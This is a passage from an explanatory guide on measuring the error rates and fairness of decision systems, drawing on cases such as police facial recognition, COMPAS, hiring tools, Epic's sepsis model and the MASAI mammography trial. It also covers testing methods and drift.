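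London's police have done much better than the invented example. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 2,400 alerts from an estimated 4.1 million faces up to 7 September, of which officers confirmed only 13 as false. About 99% of alerts were correct, with one known false alert per 315,000 faces. At those rates, a crowd of 50,000 would produce about 29 correct alerts, and six such crowds would produce about one false alert. The force uses different software with a strict threshold, and at least one passer-by in 1,800 was on its watchlist, compared with one in 10,000 in the example. In the force's trials between 2016 and 2019, fewer than one match in five was verifiably correct, according to The Justice Gap.

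These records don't measure sensitivity, because they don't include wanted people who walk past without triggering an alert. A deployment can also have a low rate of false alerts and still not be worthwhile. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a trial in which London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

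### Police tests by ethnic group

Overall error rates can conceal large differences between groups. In the 2025 test of the database search software, the differences changed direction with the threshold:

| Group | Right person found at 0.90 | Right person found at 0.80 | False match at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| **Asian** | 97.9% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| **Black** | 86.9% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
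| **Black women** | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| **Black men** | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

At a match threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches but was least likely to find Black suspects. At 0.80 it found nearly everyone who was in the database, but one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in it returned somebody else. The average for all Black people understates the rate for women, because the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. False matches harm people already in the database, because they can become suspects. Most of the people falsely matched are from the same demographic group as the person in the picture.

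The laboratory also calculated who would appear in these false matches if police searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, White men would be the largest group, with 29% of the wrong top candidates, and Black women would make up 9%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. However, Black women accounted for only about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation, so their share of the wrong top candidates would be much larger than their share of the arrests.

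A stricter threshold reduces these false matches but gives detectives fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The real database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, over 100 times as many as the test database. False matches become more common as a database grows, so a threshold that produced none in the test may produce some in use.

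Better software may remove much of this conflict. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for a new national matching service. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the algorithm found the right person in every search and made no false matches for any group, across a range of thresholds. In *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), the Home Office promises to monitor accuracy and fairness once the service is running. Monitoring will be necessary because police pictures are often worse than test pictures. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors found in November 2026 that officers had submitted blurred images and images with several faces. The inspectors also reported that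 the algorithm then in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

There is less evidence on group differences for live recognition, and official statements sometimes take a lack of evidence to mean that the software performs equally across groups. In its 2026 test, the National Physical Laboratory considered the Corsight software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three people triggered false alerts at that threshold, so almost no difference could have been significant. At a threshold of 50, ten people triggered 21 false alerts, and the difference was significant. At that threshold, with a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate for Black women was about one false alert in 375 faces, well above the suggested maximum of one in 1,000 in British police guidance.

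In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force made a similar argument about these results, calling the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If a third of them were, and false alerts were equally likely for everyone, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance only 0.3% of the time. If half of them were, the figure would be about 5%. Although ten cases are few, they are enough to justify finding out the racial makeup of the people scanned.

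Differences in sensitivity also matter. Cambridge University researchers tested live facial recognition for Essex Police in the field and found that it identified only about half of the people on the watchlist. Computer Weekly quotes their finding, published on 12 March 2026, that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other groups. It was also more likely to identify men than women. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its use of the cameras. This kind of difference gives a wanted White person a better chance of passing unnoticed than a wanted Black person, though it does not cause innocent people to be stopped. The detection rate was about half in this test but 89% in the laboratory's, where it ranged from 84% to 93% between filming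 days, which is also a reason not to rely on a single test.

### The COMPAS dispute

A better algorithm can in principle remove differences between groups in false matches, since they arise because the software has difficulty telling some faces apart. Risk scores have a further problem that better engineering cannot fully remove. ProPublica brought it to public attention in 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the COMPAS risk tool in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people with police and court records for the following two years, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

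| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: rated low, among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to receive a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same for both groups, as the last row shows. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) supported this point in the Washington Post, reporting that 60% of White and 61% of Black defendants who scored seven out of ten reoffended.

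Both sides had their figures right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using an equation that follows directly from the definitions. The equation describes a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* are true cases. FNR is the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value.

1. The system correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) people.
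2. A share PPV of all flagged people are true cases, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. The number of false flags is therefore *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. There are *N* × (1 − *p*) people who are not cases. Dividing the false flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose that 50% of group A and 40% of group B reoffend, with 1,000 people in each. The table shows what happens when a tool misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups and a deployer also tries to equalise one of the other two measures:

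| | True flags | False flags | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal PPV: group A** | 300 | 200 | 40% | 60% |
| **Equal PPV: group B** | 240 | 160 | 27% | 60% |
| **Equal FPR: group A** | 300 | 150 | 30% | 67% |
| **Equal FPR: group B** | 240 | 180 | 30% | 57% |

The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool makes no false flags. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold.

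### What the institution still has to choose

An institution can apply one threshold to everyone. People with the same score then receive the same treatment, but a larger share of the harmless people in the group with the higher base rate will be wrongly flagged. It can instead set a different threshold for each group to make their false positive rates similar. Two people with the same risk may then be treated differently because of their group, which is likely to be challenged in court in the United States.

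The best argument for a single threshold is that a group's false positive rate depends on who is in the group as well as on the tool. If police began arresting many more low-risk people from group A, the tool would correctly leave most of them unflagged, and group A's false positive rate would fall even though nobody already in the group would be better off. The best argument against a single threshold is that if police catch one group's offenders more often, a tool with equal predictive value for rearrest in both groups may not have equal predictive value for crime.

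The consequences of a flag should weigh heavily in this choice. If a flag leads to detention, a false positive deprives a harmless person of their liberty, so a large gap in false positive rates between groups needs a strong justification. Sensitivity matters more when a flag leads to an offer of extra medical care, because the people wronged are then mainly those the system misses.

A more accurate tool would still narrow the gap between the groups. If PPV rose to 90% and the false negative rate fell to 10%, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 7%, a gap of 3 points instead of 13. Equality between groups is also only one of the things that matter. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, 2024) found that the use of COMPAS in Broward County reduced confinement for every group but widened the differences between them. People could reasonably support such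 a tool if they care most about the number of people in jail, or oppose it if they care most about racial equality. An accountable institution would decide which matters more before it sees the scores, and record who made the decision.

### Validity in hiring

Employers seldom sort applicants into clear successes and failures, so researchers who study hiring instead use the *validity coefficient*, which is the correlation between applicants' selection scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. It is 0 if the scores don't predict performance at all and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

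For years, employers relied on a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the correlation with job performance at 0.51 for both structured interviews and tests of general mental ability. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered many of these figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Researchers can observe performance only among people who were hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants. This weakens the observed correlation, and earlier reviews had overcorrected for it.

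The last column below converts each coefficient into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants would also be the better worker. The conversion assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Method | Validity (2022) | Better scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
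| General mental ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

Even the best of these methods is wrong in more than a third of such comparisons. The best method can still help an employer who hires hundreds of people, but it is a poor basis for telling one applicant that they would have failed. An employer should ask the seller of any CV-screening software what the software's validity coefficient is and how the seller corrected it, and should not accept a measure of agreement with recruiters' past choices instead.

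### Bias in language-model screening

Researchers usually test screening software for bias by changing only the name on a CV and seeing whether the result changes. Recent tests have produced conflicting results, even about which groups benefit. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that rank documents by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%.

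Chat models have shown the opposite tendency. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates for 70 occupations. The models chose the candidate with the female name about 57% of the time and the candidate listed first in the prompt about 63% of the time. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed when the prompt included realistic details about the company and its selectivity. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

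A deployer cannot assume that a result from one model or prompt holds for another. It has to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use, with its own job advertisements, and repeat the test when either changes. New York City's compulsory bias audits are a different test because they compare selection rates between groups, and those rates also reflect real differences between the applicants.

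### Consistency in language models

Language models can answer the same question differently from run to run, partly because they normally choose each word with some randomness. Their answers can still vary when that randomness is turned off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab describes asking an open model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off and getting 80 different answers. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding. After He's team rewrote those calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. A deployer that runs its own model can therefore demand repeatable results, while one that rents a model over the internet may have to measure the variation instead.

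When a model chooses between two answers, the consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues can be calculated from how often two runs agree. If the model gives one answer with probability *p*, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives their measure, (2*p* − 1)². If the model accepts an applicant in 80% of runs, two runs agree 68% of the time, so almost a third of such applicants would get a different result if someone ran the file again. Newer models may not solve this by themselves, since reliability had improved little in the researchers' tests.

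Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the result more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If a model is right in 80% of independent runs on a case, a majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time. If it is right in only 40%, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

Repeating an identical prompt also cannot show whether irrelevant wording changes a model's answer. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering patients' messages to four language models. The altered messages contained typing errors, extra spaces, or hesitant or dramatic phrases, but the medical facts stayed the same. The changes made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Patients who are anxious or write poorly could therefore receive worse advice than others with the same symptoms, even from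 a model that always gives the same answer to the same message.

Before deployment, a tester can run each of a few hundred real cases several times, then run versions with different spelling, phrasing and order. The tester should measure the share of cases in which the final decision changes, since changes in a summary's wording may be harmless, and report that share separately for cases near the threshold, where a small change can reverse the decision. The tester should also check the decisions against known outcomes, because a model that rejected every applicant would be consistent but would wrongly reject the qualified ones.

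## Trials before deployment

The table lists six kinds of test for measuring a system's error rates, roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding. The tests also differ in how closely they resemble real use.

| Test | What the testers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held-out data** | Score old records that the developer set aside before training | Whether the model learned a pattern or memorised its examples | Whether the pattern holds anywhere else |
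| **External validation** | Score records from a place or period that played no part in building the model | Whether the accuracy carries over | Whether live data arrive in time and in the same form |
| **Silent trial** | Run the system on live cases but hide its outputs from those who decide | How many alerts staff would get, when, and how many would be right | What staff would do with them |
| **Test with intended users** | Give the system to the kind of people who will use it, on prepared cases | Whether people decide well with its help | Whether they would do the same with real cases |
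| **Randomised trial** | Decide by chance which real cases go through the system | Whether the system changes what happens to people | Rare harms, other places and later versions |
| **Staged release** | Start with a few sites or cases and expand only if the results stay within limits | Rare failures and the problems of routine use | What would have happened without the system |

A system that fails on old records should not go on to a test that could harm someone. A system that passes still needs the later tests, because old records contain nothing about how people will respond to it.

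### Old records and the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic's own studies at three sites found an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although outsiders had done little to check it.

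Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 843 of the 6,971 flagged stays (12%) involved sepsis, and in 660 of those, doctors had given timely antibiotics anyway. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

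Part of the gap between the two results came from the choice of proxy for sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers called this method imprecise but said Epic was not wrong in its analysis. The model's inputs may also have inflated its measured accuracy. They included antibiotics, which doctors order once they suspect an infection, so the model could score well on past records, including held-out records from the same hospitals, partly by detecting cases doctors already suspected.

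A single external validation also measures a model's performance in only one place. Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools, covering 922,754 patients or stays, found an average AUC of 0.65, but results varied so much between hospitals that the average does not reliably predict performance at any one of them.

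Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. This time the developer's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones. The four systems still differed in ways that matter to a buyer:

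| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% (last row of the table).

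In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models and that Epic advises hospitals to validate locally. The new results support both points. They also mean that a hospital cannot rely on the AUC in a brochure, even if it was reported honestly.

### Risk tools and Indigenous prisoners in Canada

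External validation has to cover the groups of people the system will judge as well as the places where it will run. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, objected that the tools' developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. The service had considered scores from some of the tools when it set his security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

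Nobody proved that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners. The expert whose evidence the trial judge accepted thought they were probably culturally biased to some degree, but could not say whether the bias was slight or profound. An appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave false results or were likely to. The Supreme Court disagreed that he needed to show this. A statute required the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate, and the question was whether it had taken them.

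The court found, by seven to two, that it had not. The service had known of the concern since 2000 but had done no research on these tools, although such research was feasible. It had looked for the same problem in other risk tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners. The court held that to keep using the five tools, the service had to study, at a minimum, whether and to what extent they worked differently for Indigenous people. The two dissenting judges read the statute as a duty to keep accurate records, including records of test scores, not a duty to validate the tests.

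The majority's reading puts the burden of testing on the prison service, which keeps the thousands of files that a validation study needs. A prisoner has no access to them. The majority also recognised that an invalid tool might underestimate risk and so endanger the public. But it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not reverse any decision about him, which he had to challenge separately.

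### Silent trials

Old records cannot show what it would be like to work with a stream of alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used data from three Boston-area hospitals that had run the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently for eleven weeks in 2024. They measured its performance by patient and by prediction, and got very different results.

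Their first method, the usual one, used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. This method does not count false alerts earlier in a septic patient's stay. The results also look better because half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, which gave them little time to trigger a false alert.

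The researchers then checked hour by hour whether the scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. This result would be closer to a nurse's experience. The hospitals had not adjusted the model to their patients, which may explain part of the poor performance. Wong and colleagues, whose hospitals had adjusted it, found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon.

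Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a rule that mutes further alerts for eight hours after each one. The AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts. A hospital that wants to follow this advice should include its muting rule in the silent trial, since the rule is part of the decision system.

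The best time for a silent trial is before the first launch. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The trial should also last long enough to cover normal variation. An eleven-week trial from August to October, for example, provides no evidence about winter.

### Tests with the intended users

A silent trial leaves out the people who will act on the output, and they can make a good model useless. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of ten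 scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants either to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the best action in 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition.

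Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and the omissions often occurred because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models' replies included an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

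Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Simulated users, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results varied less. A developer who tested only with exam questions and simulated users would have missed the problem.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, not describing their own symptoms. The finding about method is more durable because it concerns what a test leaves out. A test of a system that patients will use needs people like those patients to type the questions.

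### The MASAI trial and non-inferiority

A randomised trial can establish whether patients will be better off, which good decisions on prepared cases cannot. Chance decides who gets the new procedure, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its main results appeared in 2026, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

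In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. About 90% of mammograms therefore had a single reader. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas, but it never decided alone whether to recall a woman.

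The most important outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines figures from Gommers and colleagues with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

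| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44.2% fewer | |

The trial had a *non-inferiority* design, which tests whether a new procedure is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new procedure has another advantage, which here was saving radiologists a lot of time. Before seeing the results, the researchers set a margin of 20%, meaning they would accept the software only if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the control group's.

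The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the two rates: 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88. The rate with software was 12% lower.
2. Allow for chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18.
3. Compare the upper end with the margin. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the software passed.

The result does not show that the software reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The trial also passed narrowly. If both groups had had the same rate of interval cancers, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.35 and the trial would have failed. This could have happened even with more than 100,000 women because interval cancers are so rare that there were only about 175.

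The size of the margin is a value judgement. A margin of 20% on a rate of 1.76 per 1,000 means accepting up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for the time saved. Someone who objects to that trade could ask for a margin of 10%, which the trial would have failed to meet because its upper limit was 1.18. Setting the margin beforehand matters because researchers who have already seen the result can easily find reasons to accept 20%.

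The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the software group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for the earliest, non-invasive kind, so harmless cancers are less likely to account for the whole gain. Longer follow-up is needed to tell whether fewer women die.

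MASAI is strong evidence for using this software in this way in a programme like Sweden's. It is weaker evidence for countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because the comparison there would be different. It provides no evidence about software that reads mammograms without a radiologist.

### AI interviewers in a hiring experiment

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a similarly large trial in hiring. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

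Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Among all applicants, those in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it a month later. Since retention rose by more than offers did, the extra offers do not seem to have gone to worse candidates. Of the firm's own recruiters, 48% had predicted lower retention with the AI and only 13% had predicted higher. When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI.

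In the experiment, recruiters who conducted interviews also judged those applicants, whereas recruiters judging an AI interview had not conducted it and knew that an AI had. This weakens the comparison. Recruiters gave the AI interviews higher scores, so part of the increase in offers may come from separating the interviewer from the judge. A further group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have tested this.

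One month in a job is also a weak measure of success, though a 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* reports that the productivity of those hired did not decline. The software had technical problems in 7% of AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to an AI. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian said that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. The experiment supports using AI to gather information for such jobs, but it did not test letting AI reject anyone.

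Another hiring trial found a harm that an accuracy test would have missed. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to different kinds of interview. When applicants had to record answers with no interviewer present, the share who continued fell by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out, and women did so more often than men. The AI that scored the recordings predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as human recruiters did. An employer who looked only at that comparison would miss how many good applicants had left before the AI could score them.

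### Trials in policing and parole

Police forces can randomise places or shifts instead of people. For each shift, a force could prepare one patrol map from its software and another from its crime analysts, then choose at random which map officers follow. It should compare the results using crimes reported by the public instead of arrests, because arrests depend on where officers patrol. It would also have to check for crime in neighbouring streets, in case crime had only moved.

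Tests of accuracy cannot show whether a technology reduces crime. This limit applies to The Markup's check of PredPol in Plainfield, which was close to a silent trial because the town's police hardly used the predictions, and to the Cambridge researchers' study in Essex, which measured whom the cameras recognised. The number of arrests in London's rail trial does not show an effect on crime either, since it does not show how many arrests the same officers would have made without the cameras.

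A parole board could randomise which files include a risk score while its members still decided every case. Comparing the two sets of files would show whether the score changed the number of people released and the number later rearrested. It would not show whether the prisoners who were refused parole would have been rearrested if released.

### How many cases a test needs

As noted earlier, 300 cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 1%. That limit follows from the *rule of three*. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

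*p* = 3 / *n*

The limit is therefore 1.2% after 250 cases without an error and 0.3% after 1,000. A single error in 1,000 cases raises the limit to almost 0.5%, so testers should decide on the number of cases beforehand rather than stop while they have found no errors. The cases must also be representative and independent for the rule to hold, so ten recordings of the same volunteer do not count as ten independent cases.

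When there are errors, the 95% margin of error for a measured proportion *p* is approximately

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a trial measures a sensitivity of 80% in 100 people with the disease, the margin of error is 7.8 percentage points either way. With 400 such people it is 3.9 points, so halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Only people who have the disease count toward this sample size. In the Boston-area hospitals, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, a tester would need about 12,000 stays to get 400 cases.

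Each subgroup needs its own cases, which makes testing much more expensive. Tuttle and colleagues had almost 32,000 stays, but some groups had few cases of sepsis:

| Group | Stays | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 34** | 7,647 | 54 | 35% | ±13 points |
| **Over 69** | 7,808 | 550 | 67% | ±4 points |
| **Black patients** | 4,015 | 77 | 60% | ±11 points |
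| **White patients** | 20,029 | 775 | 63% | ±3 points |

The difference between the age groups is much larger than the margins of error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At the threshold Epic recommended for initial evaluation, the model missed almost two-thirds of sepsis cases among younger patients. Its AUC for these patients was 0.87, so it ranked them well, and a lower threshold would catch more of the cases.

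The comparison by race is less certain. Tuttle and colleagues describe performance as similar, but their figures are consistent with a sensitivity for Black patients from 15 points lower to 8 points higher than for White patients. To measure sensitivity for Black patients to within 5 points, the study would have needed about 370 sepsis cases among them, or roughly 19,000 stays. A deployer that cannot collect that many cases can pool data with other hospitals, or at least report the margin of error instead of calling the groups equal.

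Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester compares 20 groups with the overall average at 95% confidence, about one will look different by chance even if none is. The tester should therefore list the groups and set the largest acceptable gap before the test begins.

### Staged release and drift

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a harm never occurred among the 53,043 women in MASAI's software group, it could still affect as many as one woman in about 17,700, by the rule of three. A staged release limits such harms by starting with a few sites or low-risk cases, as Utah did when it restricted its prescription pilot to renewals. Before the release starts, the deployer sets the conditions for expanding, pausing and stopping it.

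MASAI included an early check of this kind. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the first 80,033 women, screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without. False positives were 1.5% in both groups, so the trial could continue. Results have also been good in wider use elsewhere. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while slightly fewer women had to return for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither the German nor the Danish study assigned women at random, so other differences may explain some of the improvement.

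A system that passed every test can still become less reliable after launch, which engineers call *drift*. Patients, crimes and job markets change, and so do the ways staff record them. The provider may also change the software. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its software, and researchers in Norway compared that version with version 2.1 on the same kind of mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%. That is probably an improvement, but MASAI used the top score to decide who got a second reader, so a clinic that installs the update is using a somewhat different procedure from the one in the trial.

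The system can also change the data that testers use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. The alert could then appear correct partly because of the orders it prompted. The researchers checked for this by comparing the rate of sepsis before and after the launch, and found no significant change.

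Deployers should decide in advance what will trigger a retest, because stopping becomes harder once staff rely on a system. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model. Some triggers are events:

- The provider updates the model or the software that feeds it.
- Staff start to measure or record an input or an outcome differently.
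- The deployer adds a site or a new group of people.
- Someone changes the threshold, the muting rule or who receives the alerts.
- A fixed period, such as a year, has passed since the last test.

Other triggers for retesting are measurements. Suppose a hospital's model flags 400 patients a month and 20% of them turn out to have sepsis. If that underlying rate doesn't change, the monthly figure will still vary by chance, falling between about 16% and 24% in 95% of months. If the hospital retests whenever the figure falls below 16%, it will have a false alarm about once in 40 months, while a real fall to 12% would almost certainly trigger a retest in the first month. Staff also need to check a random sample of patients whom the model did not flag, because the share of correct alerts doesn't measure missed cases.

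Each trigger needs a named person with the authority to suspend the system, and a procedure that staff can use while it is suspended. If a hospital has no other way to screen for sepsis, that person will find it very hard to switch the system off, even when a trigger has been met.

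## Limits on what the system may decide alone

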